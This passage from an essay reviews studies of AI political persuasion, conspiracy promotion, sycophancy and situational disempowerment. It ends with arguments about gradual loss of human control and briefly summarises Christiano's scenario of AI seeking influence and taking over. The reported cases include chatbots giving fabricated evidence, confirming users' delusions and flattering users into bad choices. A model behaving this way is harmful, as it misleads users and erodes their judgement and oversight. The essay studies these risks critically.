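The largest body of evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one side of a political issue, out of 707 in total. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average across versions of the experiment, they ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. About 40% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained a month later.

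In these experiments, giving the model information about each person added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average, though many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments in this way. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped more, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible.

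Extra training for persuasion made chatbots as much as 51% more persuasive. In the most successful method, a second model learned from earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the most advanced AI.

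The most persuasive versions tended to make the most factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would shift people's views by 15.9 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

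Lies do not appear to persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy seen in persuasive models looks more like a by-product of making so many claims. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made it 3.5 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by about 12.5 points, though the company presumably intended neither change.

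Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

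This is less mysterious than a special power over the mind, but it still makes it harder for people to judge what they hear. Nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Whether people felt their partner had lied was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. By Simon's definition, these people received reasons they could inspect, but in practice they could inspect only a few. A fast stream of partly false claims therefore lies somewhere between persuasion and manipulation.

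### Whether the truth has an advantage

AI can also argue people out of false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An OpenAI model then answered that evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop persisted two months later. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could hardly change such beliefs, because the beliefs satisfy a need for certainty or control.

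Science later issued an expression of concern about the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Phelan, who summarised the problem for the journal's publisher, said the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, which still showed the 20% fall and its persistence.

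AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were each unsure about a conspiracy theory they had chosen themselves. They told a model to argue either for or against the theory. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

| Model tested by Costello and colleagues | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points out of 100) | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
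|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After standard GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

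When the researchers let the models lie, the truth had no consistent advantage in changing beliefs. In the first two experiments, people even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than those against it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracies but left it about as good at debunking them as before. It could still mislead people a little by selecting true facts and leaving out context.

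When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to raise belief in the theories, it complied in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that favour the truth, but as of early 2026 several leading developers had not done so.

Other results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory shifted belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people, compared with 7% when arguing for one. People whom AI had argued out of a theory became much less willing to share it in mock social media posts, while those it had argued into one became only slightly more willing. Correcting the false claims more than undid the harm, but the researchers did this straight away, and someone misled by a chatbot at home may never hear a correction.

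### Why a paid experiment may not carry over to an election

Researchers pay people to talk politics with a chatbot, so unlike a political campaign, they can be sure that people hear the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

Researchers built an AI chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

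One open conversation moved opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. When the researchers treated one question as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1 point, which could have been chance.

The chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But lack of exposure wasn't the only reason. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't move any further. A passing remark in a chat about household bills is presumably much less persuasive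 than a whole conversation about basic income.

Hidden persuasion also led people to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to recommend it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), a chatbot was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. A company that steers its users too obviously may therefore lose both their business and its influence over them. One obvious case occurred in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

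A company might achieve a larger effect than the field experiment found, because Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. But they chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so the effect on a choice between well-known candidates might be even smaller than the one they found.

A campaign's effects fade over time, too. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In an election, the other side can also reply, perhaps using the same AI.

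A change of opinion may not lead to a change in behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that AI raised the signing of real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. A shift in opinion is therefore a poor guide to how many people will act, and a 10-point change on an opinion scale can't be converted directly into votes.

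During the 2026 American midterms, some campaigns used AI to exchange texts with voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. But a small effect could easily go unnoticed. Suppose a third of voters use a chatbot that moves 1% of them from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the gap between them changes by two-thirds of a percentage point. That could decide a close election, and nobody could detect the chatbot's effect from the result.

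### Situational disempowerment in everyday use

Most people don't use chatbots mainly for politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. People also ask about their partners, health and families, and a chatbot can steer them on these subjects even when no campaign is behind it.

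Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for situational disempowerment. By their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might distort the person's picture of reality by convincing them that the forest, which contains endangered species, is just degraded scrubland. Their value judgement would be distorted if they knew the facts and cared about the forest, but gave in to pressure from the AI to put economic needs first. Their action would be distorted if they still wanted to protect the forest but, being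 short of time, had the AI write their public comment, and it failed to express their view.

This differs from deskilling because it concerns what happens in a particular situation, not what someone is able to do. The person with the forest could have written a good comment.

The hardest part of the definition to apply is the one about values. If someone changes their mind about the forest after hearing a good argument, an observer may not be able to tell whether they gave in to pressure or worked out what they really cared about. Transcripts rarely settle this, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment:

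- Reality distortion potential: the AI confirms or fails to challenge a false or doubtful belief, or makes up information.
- Value judgement distortion potential: the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values, for example by sending a break-up message that the AI wrote.

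The potential for harm does not always lead to actual harm. The researchers give the example of a doctor, who could harm a patient by controlling access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. Whether harm occurs depends on what the doctor does. Similarly, someone might ask a chatbot for a break-up message and then delete it instead of sending it.

The researchers used Claude to grade each conversation as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential. Its grades were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, which is a forgiving standard on a scale with only four levels. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds was rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

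These rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. In one group of conversations about romantic relationships, Claude called people's partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, though it had presumably heard only one side.

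The researchers looked for evidence of actual harm, such as signs that people had adopted a false belief, acted on one, or regretted something they had done. They found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some people had sent messages that Claude wrote and later said things like "it wasn't me". They found no actual distortion of value judgements. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who has taken on a chatbot's values may not notice, and someone who regrets its advice may never go back to say so.

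### What the rates could mean in numbers of people

Sharma and colleagues suppose that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day. At a rate of 0.076%, about 76,000 of those would show severe reality distortion potential. At the rates for actual harm, about 48,000 would show signs of a distorted belief and about 18,000 would show signs of a distorted action.

To turn conversations into people, suppose that 100 million people have one conversation a day each. If the same 76,000 people had all the severe conversations every day, then 76,000 people would be affected over a year. If the risk were the same for everyone in every conversation, the chance of having at least one in a year would be

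1 − (1 − 0.00076)³⁶⁵ ≈ 24%,

or about 24 million people. The real number under these assumptions lies somewhere in between. It is probably well below 24 million, because someone who believes that the neighbours are spying on them is likely to come back to the subject. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so their data can't narrow the range. Their rates also come from Claude alone, and other chatbots may do better or worse.

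The problem may be growing. The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common over that time, rising sharply around June 2025. Signs of actual harm increased that summer, then fell at the end of the period.

Nobody knows what caused the rise. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the new models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users asked more personal questions over the period, but potential also rose within the most personal subjects. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. The people who leave ratings may also have changed, because as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer users complain about them and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. In that case,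 conversations in general might not have become riskier.

### How approval can train a model to flatter

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to others. Ratings were also above average when someone had actually adopted a false belief, but well below average when someone had acted against their own values. This is probably because people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, while people who adopt a false belief think the chatbot helped them.

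Developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. In a common method, people compare a model's answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people slightly prefer agreement to correction, the preference model can learn this, and the chatbot can learn to agree with users.

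Training can turn people's slight preference for one kind of answer into a chatbot's strong tendency to give it. Suppose 55% of people prefer a flattering answer and 45% prefer a frank one. A chatbot that always gave the more popular answer would flatter everyone, including the 45% who didn't want it. Real training doesn't usually go that far, because developers also reward accuracy and other qualities, and many now train models on written principles as well as on people's choices.

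Sharma and colleagues tested one of these preference models, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. Its choices neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor substantially increased it. So training on preferences need not make a chatbot much more disempowering, but using this preference model wouldn't have solved the problem of disempowering answers.

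Flattery can also harm people who aren't part of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied real conflicts between people and found that those who dealt with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister, for example, may leave such a conversation feeling understood but less likely to apologise to her.

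A person's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether advice was good. The developer never hears from the sister, or from someone who realises a year later that the advice was bad.

### Chatbots and delusions

The most alarming reports are of people who develop delusions while using chatbots. The evidence consists of individual cases and rates in large sets of conversations, and both are easy to overinterpret.

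Sharma and colleagues cite an article by the psychiatrist Østergaard and others (2025) on delusional experiences that emerge from chatbot conversations, sometimes called "AI psychosis". Such cases warrant investigation because serious harm followed long conversations. But they can't show how common the problem is or, on their own, whether the chatbot caused it. A person who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the illness. Chalkidis and Søgaard mention estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI. Among that many people, some would develop delusions even if chatbots had no effect.

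The conversations with Claude do show that chatbots sometimes reinforce such beliefs. In one group, users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as evidence that people were watching or persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. Users, rather than Claude, suggested most of these ideas and asked for reassurance. Claude gave it, and the claims usually grew as the conversation went on.

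In one group of about 50 conversations, users acted on conspiracy theories and other distorted beliefs they had come to hold. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most still held these beliefs when the conversation ended.

None of this evidence measures the rate of delusions. The 0.076% figure also covers made-up information, which can mislead a healthy person. It counts conversations rather than people, and nobody examined the users to make a diagnosis. To learn whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers would need to follow similar people who use chatbots by different amounts and compare how many develop delusions. It is well established that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not how often it causes one in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

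Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences in 2025 and found only 10 on any cognitive or mental health risk.

### Flattering friends and better models

People sought out flattering advisers long before AI existed. A friend who hears one side of a break-up may well call the other person a narcissist, and fortune-tellers have long sold certainty about the future. Sharma and colleagues did not compare Claude with human advisers, so their results can't show that it distorts people's judgement more often than friends do. A chatbot that is only sometimes sycophantic could be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have asked a worse adviser.

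Still, friends have some advantages over chatbots. A friend may have met the partner, may remember saying the same thing about the last one, and may eventually lose patience. Most people also have more than one friend, and the others may disagree. A chatbot often has only the user's account, and it can keep agreeing for 200 messages. When a popular model tends to flatter its users, the same flaw affects the advice that millions of people get.

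A chatbot can also correct errors, as one did in a study of people who believed in conspiracy theories. It can draw on more facts than most friends can, and it may answer a strange belief more patiently and without ridicule. However, the researchers had told the model to challenge those beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed with them, and someone looking for reassurance is unlikely to ask a chatbot to challenge what they believe.

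Some people are easier to steer than others. In the 2026 experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. Frequent users were harder to persuade, so heavy use doesn't necessarily make people gullible. Experience may teach people to be sceptical, but sceptical people may also use AI differently.

Newer models may flatter and mislead less. About 60% of the conversations in the December 2025 sample were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced with much more capable models. But greater capability doesn't guarantee honesty. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while 89% of the claims Gemini 3 Pro made in support of them were false, though both were among the most advanced models at the time. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how recent it is. A model that refuses to promote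 conspiracy theories might still flatter users, for example by telling a man he was right to stop speaking to his brother.

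## Loss of human control without a takeover

The argument's fifth premise is that people losing skills, accepting AI output without checking it and being steered by AI could together end human control over society, even if no machine ever seizes power. This goes beyond harm to individuals. A chatbot that encourages a man to cut off his brother may do him real harm, but he still lives in a country with elections, courts and employers who need his work.

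### Why individual harms don't simply add up

A society can manage its affairs even though most of its members lack the skills to do so. Few voters could run a central bank or check the design of a bridge. They rely on a small number of people who can, and on rivals, journalists and courts to catch mistakes. If AI made nine in ten people worse at arithmetic but didn't affect engineers' skills, engineers could still design safe bridges.

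People could also lose collective control without anyone's mind getting worse. Sharma and colleagues distinguish situational disempowerment from living in a world that doesn't match one's values. Someone who values deep friendships may understand her situation and act on what she cares about, yet be lonely because her friends live far away. Similarly, citizens might all reason well and still have little influence over an economy that runs without them. Experiments on chatbot users therefore can't settle the fifth premise.

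Harms to individuals threaten collective control mainly when they affect people whose job is oversight, such as auditors and judges, or when millions of people make the same mistake because they consulted the same system. Sharma and colleagues add that harms can compound within one person's life, because acting on a distorted belief changes the person's circumstances, which then shape the next decision. This is plausible, but they could not observe it because they examined each conversation separately.

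### Two accounts from 2019

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out that AI is easiest to train for goals that people can measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Bob can't use trial and error to decide whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether he chose well. Christiano expects that as AI improves, society will get much better at tasks like persuading Bob than at tasks like helping him choose well.

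People would notice some of the resulting problems and correct the measures. But as the system grew more complex, they would need AI to make the corrections, and that AI would itself be pursuing a measurable goal. Most people would get richer for a while, and thoughtful people would disagree, perhaps indefinitely, about whether anything was wrong.

Christiano's post offers only limited support for a peaceful loss of control, because its second half describes AI systems that seek influence and eventually turn on people. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that readers had missed this and thought the story involved no robot armies. Christiano replied that badly chosen goals alone would probably not lead to killing in the short term, but he agreed that a robot takeover would come shortly afterwards, perhaps within about a year. In his full account, the peaceful phase is mainly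 the period when people lose their last chance to prevent the takeover.

In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) describes a slower decline that doesn't require hostile machines. He estimates that more than 100 billion people have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. This was necessary because written knowledge was of no use until someone learned it. Machines that can use the knowledge themselves remove the practical reason to learn it. Each person may then sensibly decide that years of study are pointless, but if everyone does so, humanity loses its autonomy, which Russell calls enfeeblement.

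Well-designed machines might refuse to do everything for people, much as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. But Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that exertion is tiring, so people may build machines that are slightly too helpful. He thinks the remedy has to be cultural. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that scientific curiosity is a product of thousands of years of culture and could decay quickly once learning no longer serves a purpose.

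Chess shows that people don't always abandon a skill once machines surpass them. They study it harder than ever because they enjoy it. That enjoyment could keep chess alive for centuries, but people could still stop learning things they don't enjoy, such as how the pension system works.

### Why institutions serve people

Russell's account depends on people becoming lazy or ignorant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even alert, well-educated people could lose control, because institutions might stop needing them.

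People influence institutions openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't function without them. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and a company needs staff, so both have to keep these people reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

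States that live on oil are the closest thing to a test of what happens when a government needs its people less. Their rulers need less tax from citizens and are often less attentive to them. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. So a government's need for its people is one of several supports for democracy, and a country with strong institutions might keep them after that need declines.

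One objection is that people would still have their votes and their property. A majority could vote to tax AI companies and distribute the money, and those companies' shareholders could live well without working. Many pensioners already live on returns from savings, and governments support severely disabled people who will never pay income tax.

Votes and property protect people only if someone enforces their rights. If a president ignores an election today, he needs officials and soldiers to go along with him, and some will refuse. Automated officials and soldiers would refuse only if someone had designed them to. Most people also own too little to live on, so without wages they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Pensioners and disabled people today are in a different position because they have working relatives and fellow voters whom the government does need. Votes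 and property would not necessarily become worthless, but they would protect people less.

### Whether AI differs from experts and officials

AI reduces the need for people when it does their work and their thinking. One could reply that most people have long left this thinking to institutions. Ministries, banks and scientific committees make decisions that few outsiders understand, yet citizens of modern countries don't usually feel disempowered.

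But these experts are people who pay the taxes and use the hospitals they help to run, and they can resign, strike or talk to a journalist. A tax inspector ordered to harass the government's critics might do any of these. Experts often fail to resist, and a well-designed AI system might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened official. But replacing experts with AI removes a protection that, though unreliable, doesn't depend on good design.

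AI could also strengthen human judgement, for instance by explaining a budget to voters or finding the flaw in a minister's argument. Shulman went further, arguing to Christiano that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as social media that maximises clicks. If they could no longer do that, he argued, they would soon lose nearly everything, so he considered a long, half-controlled decline unlikely. Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

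Much depends on whom the AI is trustworthy for. An insurer's system might do exactly what the insurer wants and reject as many claims as the law allows. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* explains that people could lose control even if developers prevented AI from scheming against them. Shulman's reply works if people as a whole can direct AI at shared problems, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that ability.

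### What competition rewards

Kulveit and colleagues think competition would make it difficult for institutions to keep people in charge out of principle if they no longer needed them, because a company that keeps slower, more expensive human staff loses business to one that doesn't. Christiano likewise expects that any states that restrained AI would rapidly fall behind economically and militarily.

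Sharma and colleagues suggest that this pressure will start before AI can work alone, when people without AI compete with people who use it. Suppose a charity worker writes ten appeals a week, and a colleague with a chatbot writes a hundred that raise more money in total but exaggerate in ways the colleague would never have chosen. The charity will probably prefer the colleague's method. Work that matters to the economy and culture could then drift away from human values even though a person still signs every piece.

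Institutions also lose out to competitors when their AI gives bad advice. A company whose AI misjudges its customers loses them, and an army that relies on faulty targeting wins fewer battles. Institutions therefore have a strong reason to check AI for mistakes that hurt them, but competition does little to correct advice that is profitable for a company and harms its neighbours or weakens its users' judgement. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no apparent economic reason for AI companies to encourage people to use their products less. They searched the technical documents for seven leading model families and found little attention to deskilling and addiction compared with risks such as hate speech and cyberattacks.

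Governments can change what competition rewards. A rule that a doctor must examine every patient raises costs for all hospitals but gives none of them an advantage. Such rules are much harder to apply between rival states, so the competition argument is stronger for armies than for hospitals.

### When losses feed on each other

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human control in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and the resulting laws can increase its earnings further. AI-generated entertainment and news can change what voters want, including how much they mind losing control. The researchers argue that many limited losses could in this way become a permanent loss of control for humanity as a whole.

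Reinforcement alone doesn't produce a runaway decline. Suppose that losing one unit of influence in any area leads to the loss of a further *r* units elsewhere, each of which leads to another *r*, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total loss is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5, the original loss doubles and then stops growing. The decline continues until nothing is left only if *r* is 1 or more. Nobody can measure influence in such units, but the formula helps identify a gap in the argument. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that *r* is above zero, but much weaker ones to think that it reaches 1.

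In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) makes the related criticism that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they treat technology as the main force in history and neglect conflict and deliberate choice. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He also points out that predictions can change behaviour, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a sound bank. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment might provoke the resistance that prevents it.

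Most Americans already tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, which is some sign of such resistance. But protest can fail. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would mostly be badly directed. Jedlička's argument makes a smooth loss of control look unlikely, but a society could also lose control after years of strikes, bans and reversals.

Other researchers build on this idea in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which includes a flowchart in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of viable jobs until they can't afford to survive. The flowchart makes the economic route clearer, but it treats poverty and loss of control as one problem. Kulveit and colleagues would still count people as disempowered if a government paid them all a generous income but left them with no say in anything.

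### A benefits office, step by step

An institution could lose control without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose that each year an agency receives 100,000 disability benefit claims and its 200 caseworkers each work 1,700 hours.

An agency begins by using AI to summarise medical files. Its caseworkers still read the files and make the decisions. The summaries are good, so the agency asks the system for recommendations too. The caseworkers agree with nearly all of them, and the finance ministry asks why it is still paying 200 caseworkers. The agency stops replacing those who retire.

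| Stage | Time per claim | What staff can check | What they can refuse | What they can replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summarises, 200 staff decide | 3 hours 24 minutes | Every claim, from the original file | Any summary, at no cost | The AI, within days |
| AI recommends, 40 staff approve | 41 minutes | Claims that look odd | A recommendation, if they write down their reasons | The AI, after a year or two of hiring and training |
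| AI decides, 10 staff monitor | 10 minutes | Whether the paperwork is complete | A handful of decisions before a backlog forms | One AI system, with another |

By the last stage, most of the remaining staff have never decided a claim by themselves. Parliament has also replaced 30 categories of disability with 3,000, since no person has to remember the rules any more. The new categories are fairer, but nobody can apply them by hand.

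At every stage, the agency's director has the legal power to overrule any decision and switch the system off. But she has real control only if she would find out when decisions went wrong, could order something different, and could accept the consequences. At the last stage she would probably learn of a problem only from newspapers or appeals, and if she switched the system off, 100,000 people would wait for their money. She loses real control somewhere in the second stage, when the agency can no longer return to working without the system soon enough to pay people on time.

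Christiano describes a much larger version in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He says that if people delegated their work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could also stop them from taking it back. The benefits system couldn't stop anyone from taking work back, but the director leaves it on because she needs it.

The agency could have kept much of its control cheaply by having four caseworkers decide 2,000 randomly chosen claims a year from the original files, without seeing the AI's answers. If they disagreed with the AI on 5% of these claims, the disagreement rate across all claims would probably be between 4% and 6%. The four would also keep their skills, so they could notice trouble and train others, though they couldn't run the agency alone. But it would be hard to persuade the finance ministry to pay four people to redo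 work that looks finished.

It is also unclear who gained the control that the director lost. It may have passed to other humans, such as the company that supplies the system or the minister who approves its instructions. Much of the apparent loss of human control could therefore be most people losing control to a few. That would be bad, but Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger claim. For humanity as a whole to be disempowered, the company and the minister must also be unable to change course, because they depend on similar systems and fear their competitors. This claim is the least supported part of the argument.

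### Whether willing dependence is a harm

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could end up materially comfortable but with no influence over what happens. If AI runs the economy and the state well, and people are healthy, content, and stopped making decisions because they preferred not to, it isn't obvious that anyone has harmed them.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that people want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, not just have the experience of doing so.

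If he is right, contentment doesn't prove that the dependent people have lost nothing. But unlike people in the machine, they aren't being deceived. Their friendships are real, and so are any novels they write. They have given up only their part in running society, which most people today hardly have either. Reluctance to plug in may also come partly from dislike of change, since someone who learned that she had been in the machine all along might well choose to stay.

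The better objection to willing dependence is that people may not have freely chosen it. Russell notes that a machine could gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Their consent would then do little to justify the dependence, because the system that benefits from that consent helped produce it. Even if the first generation chose freely, its grandchildren would grow up without the knowledge to choose anything else.

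A retired couple who let an adviser manage their savings can dismiss him, but a society that let AI run its affairs might not be able to take back control. If it could and people simply didn't want to, it would be hard to say that anyone had wronged them, though Russell would still call a human race without purpose a disaster. If it couldn't, people's comfort would depend on the system continuing to treat them well, and they would have no remedy if it stopped, so even someone who cares only about welfare has reason to worry.

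### Signs that it is happening

The theory is hard to test. It is compatible with prosperity or poverty, protest or contentment, and Christiano even expects informed people to disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. Unless its supporters say in advance what they expect to see, they could interpret almost any future as confirmation.

Researchers could test the claim that institutions such as governments serve people because they need them. If it is right, public opinion should have less effect on policy in countries where taxes on wages make up a shrinking share of revenue. If public opinion kept its effect there for decades, the claim would look wrong. Researchers could also track how many official decisions no person has assessed, and how much of what people read and watch comes from AI.

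Some obvious measures of human control would be misleading. If caseworkers rarely overrule an AI system, they may have stopped thinking, or the system may rarely be wrong. An agency could find out which by planting errors and counting how many the staff catch. Labour's share of national income is easy to find in official statistics, but it also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, and people can lose income without losing political influence.

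Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to monitor human influence but don't report any measurements. Sharma and colleagues mainly rated the potential of single conversations to disempower the user, which doesn't measure who controls a country. Until someone tracks institutions over several years, the fifth premise rests on plausible mechanisms and comparisons with cases such as the oil states.

The ability to manage without AI would be among the easiest things to test. Hospitals already switch to their backup generators from time to time to check that they work. A benefits office could turn off its AI for a week each year and measure how many claims its staff decided correctly and how long they took.

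## The benefits that early control could cost

People would lose little if a benefits office turned off its AI for a week each year. They would lose more under broader limits on AI, because they already gain a good deal from using it. The argument's sixth premise is that early control is worth the benefits lost, so the case for early control depends on how large those benefits are and how many of them a given limit would remove.

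### Learning with an AI tutor

Some of AI's best-measured benefits are to human thinking. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and his colleagues ran a trial with 194 students on an introductory course. Some learned a topic in class while others learned it in their rooms from an AI tutor, and the next week they swapped for a second topic. The tutor ran on ChatGPT, but the researchers gave it the correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. The classes were a demanding comparison because Kestin's students work on problems together instead of sitting through lectures.

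The median test score was 4.5 after the AI lessons and 3.5 after the classes. Kestin's team reported that students gained more than twice as much with the tutor, but they calculated this by subtracting the same pre-test score, 2.75, from everyone's result. A re-analysis of their data, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2026), compares each student's result with their own pre-test score and finds a median gain about 30% larger with the tutor. That is still impressive, though it comes from two lessons, each followed immediately by a test.

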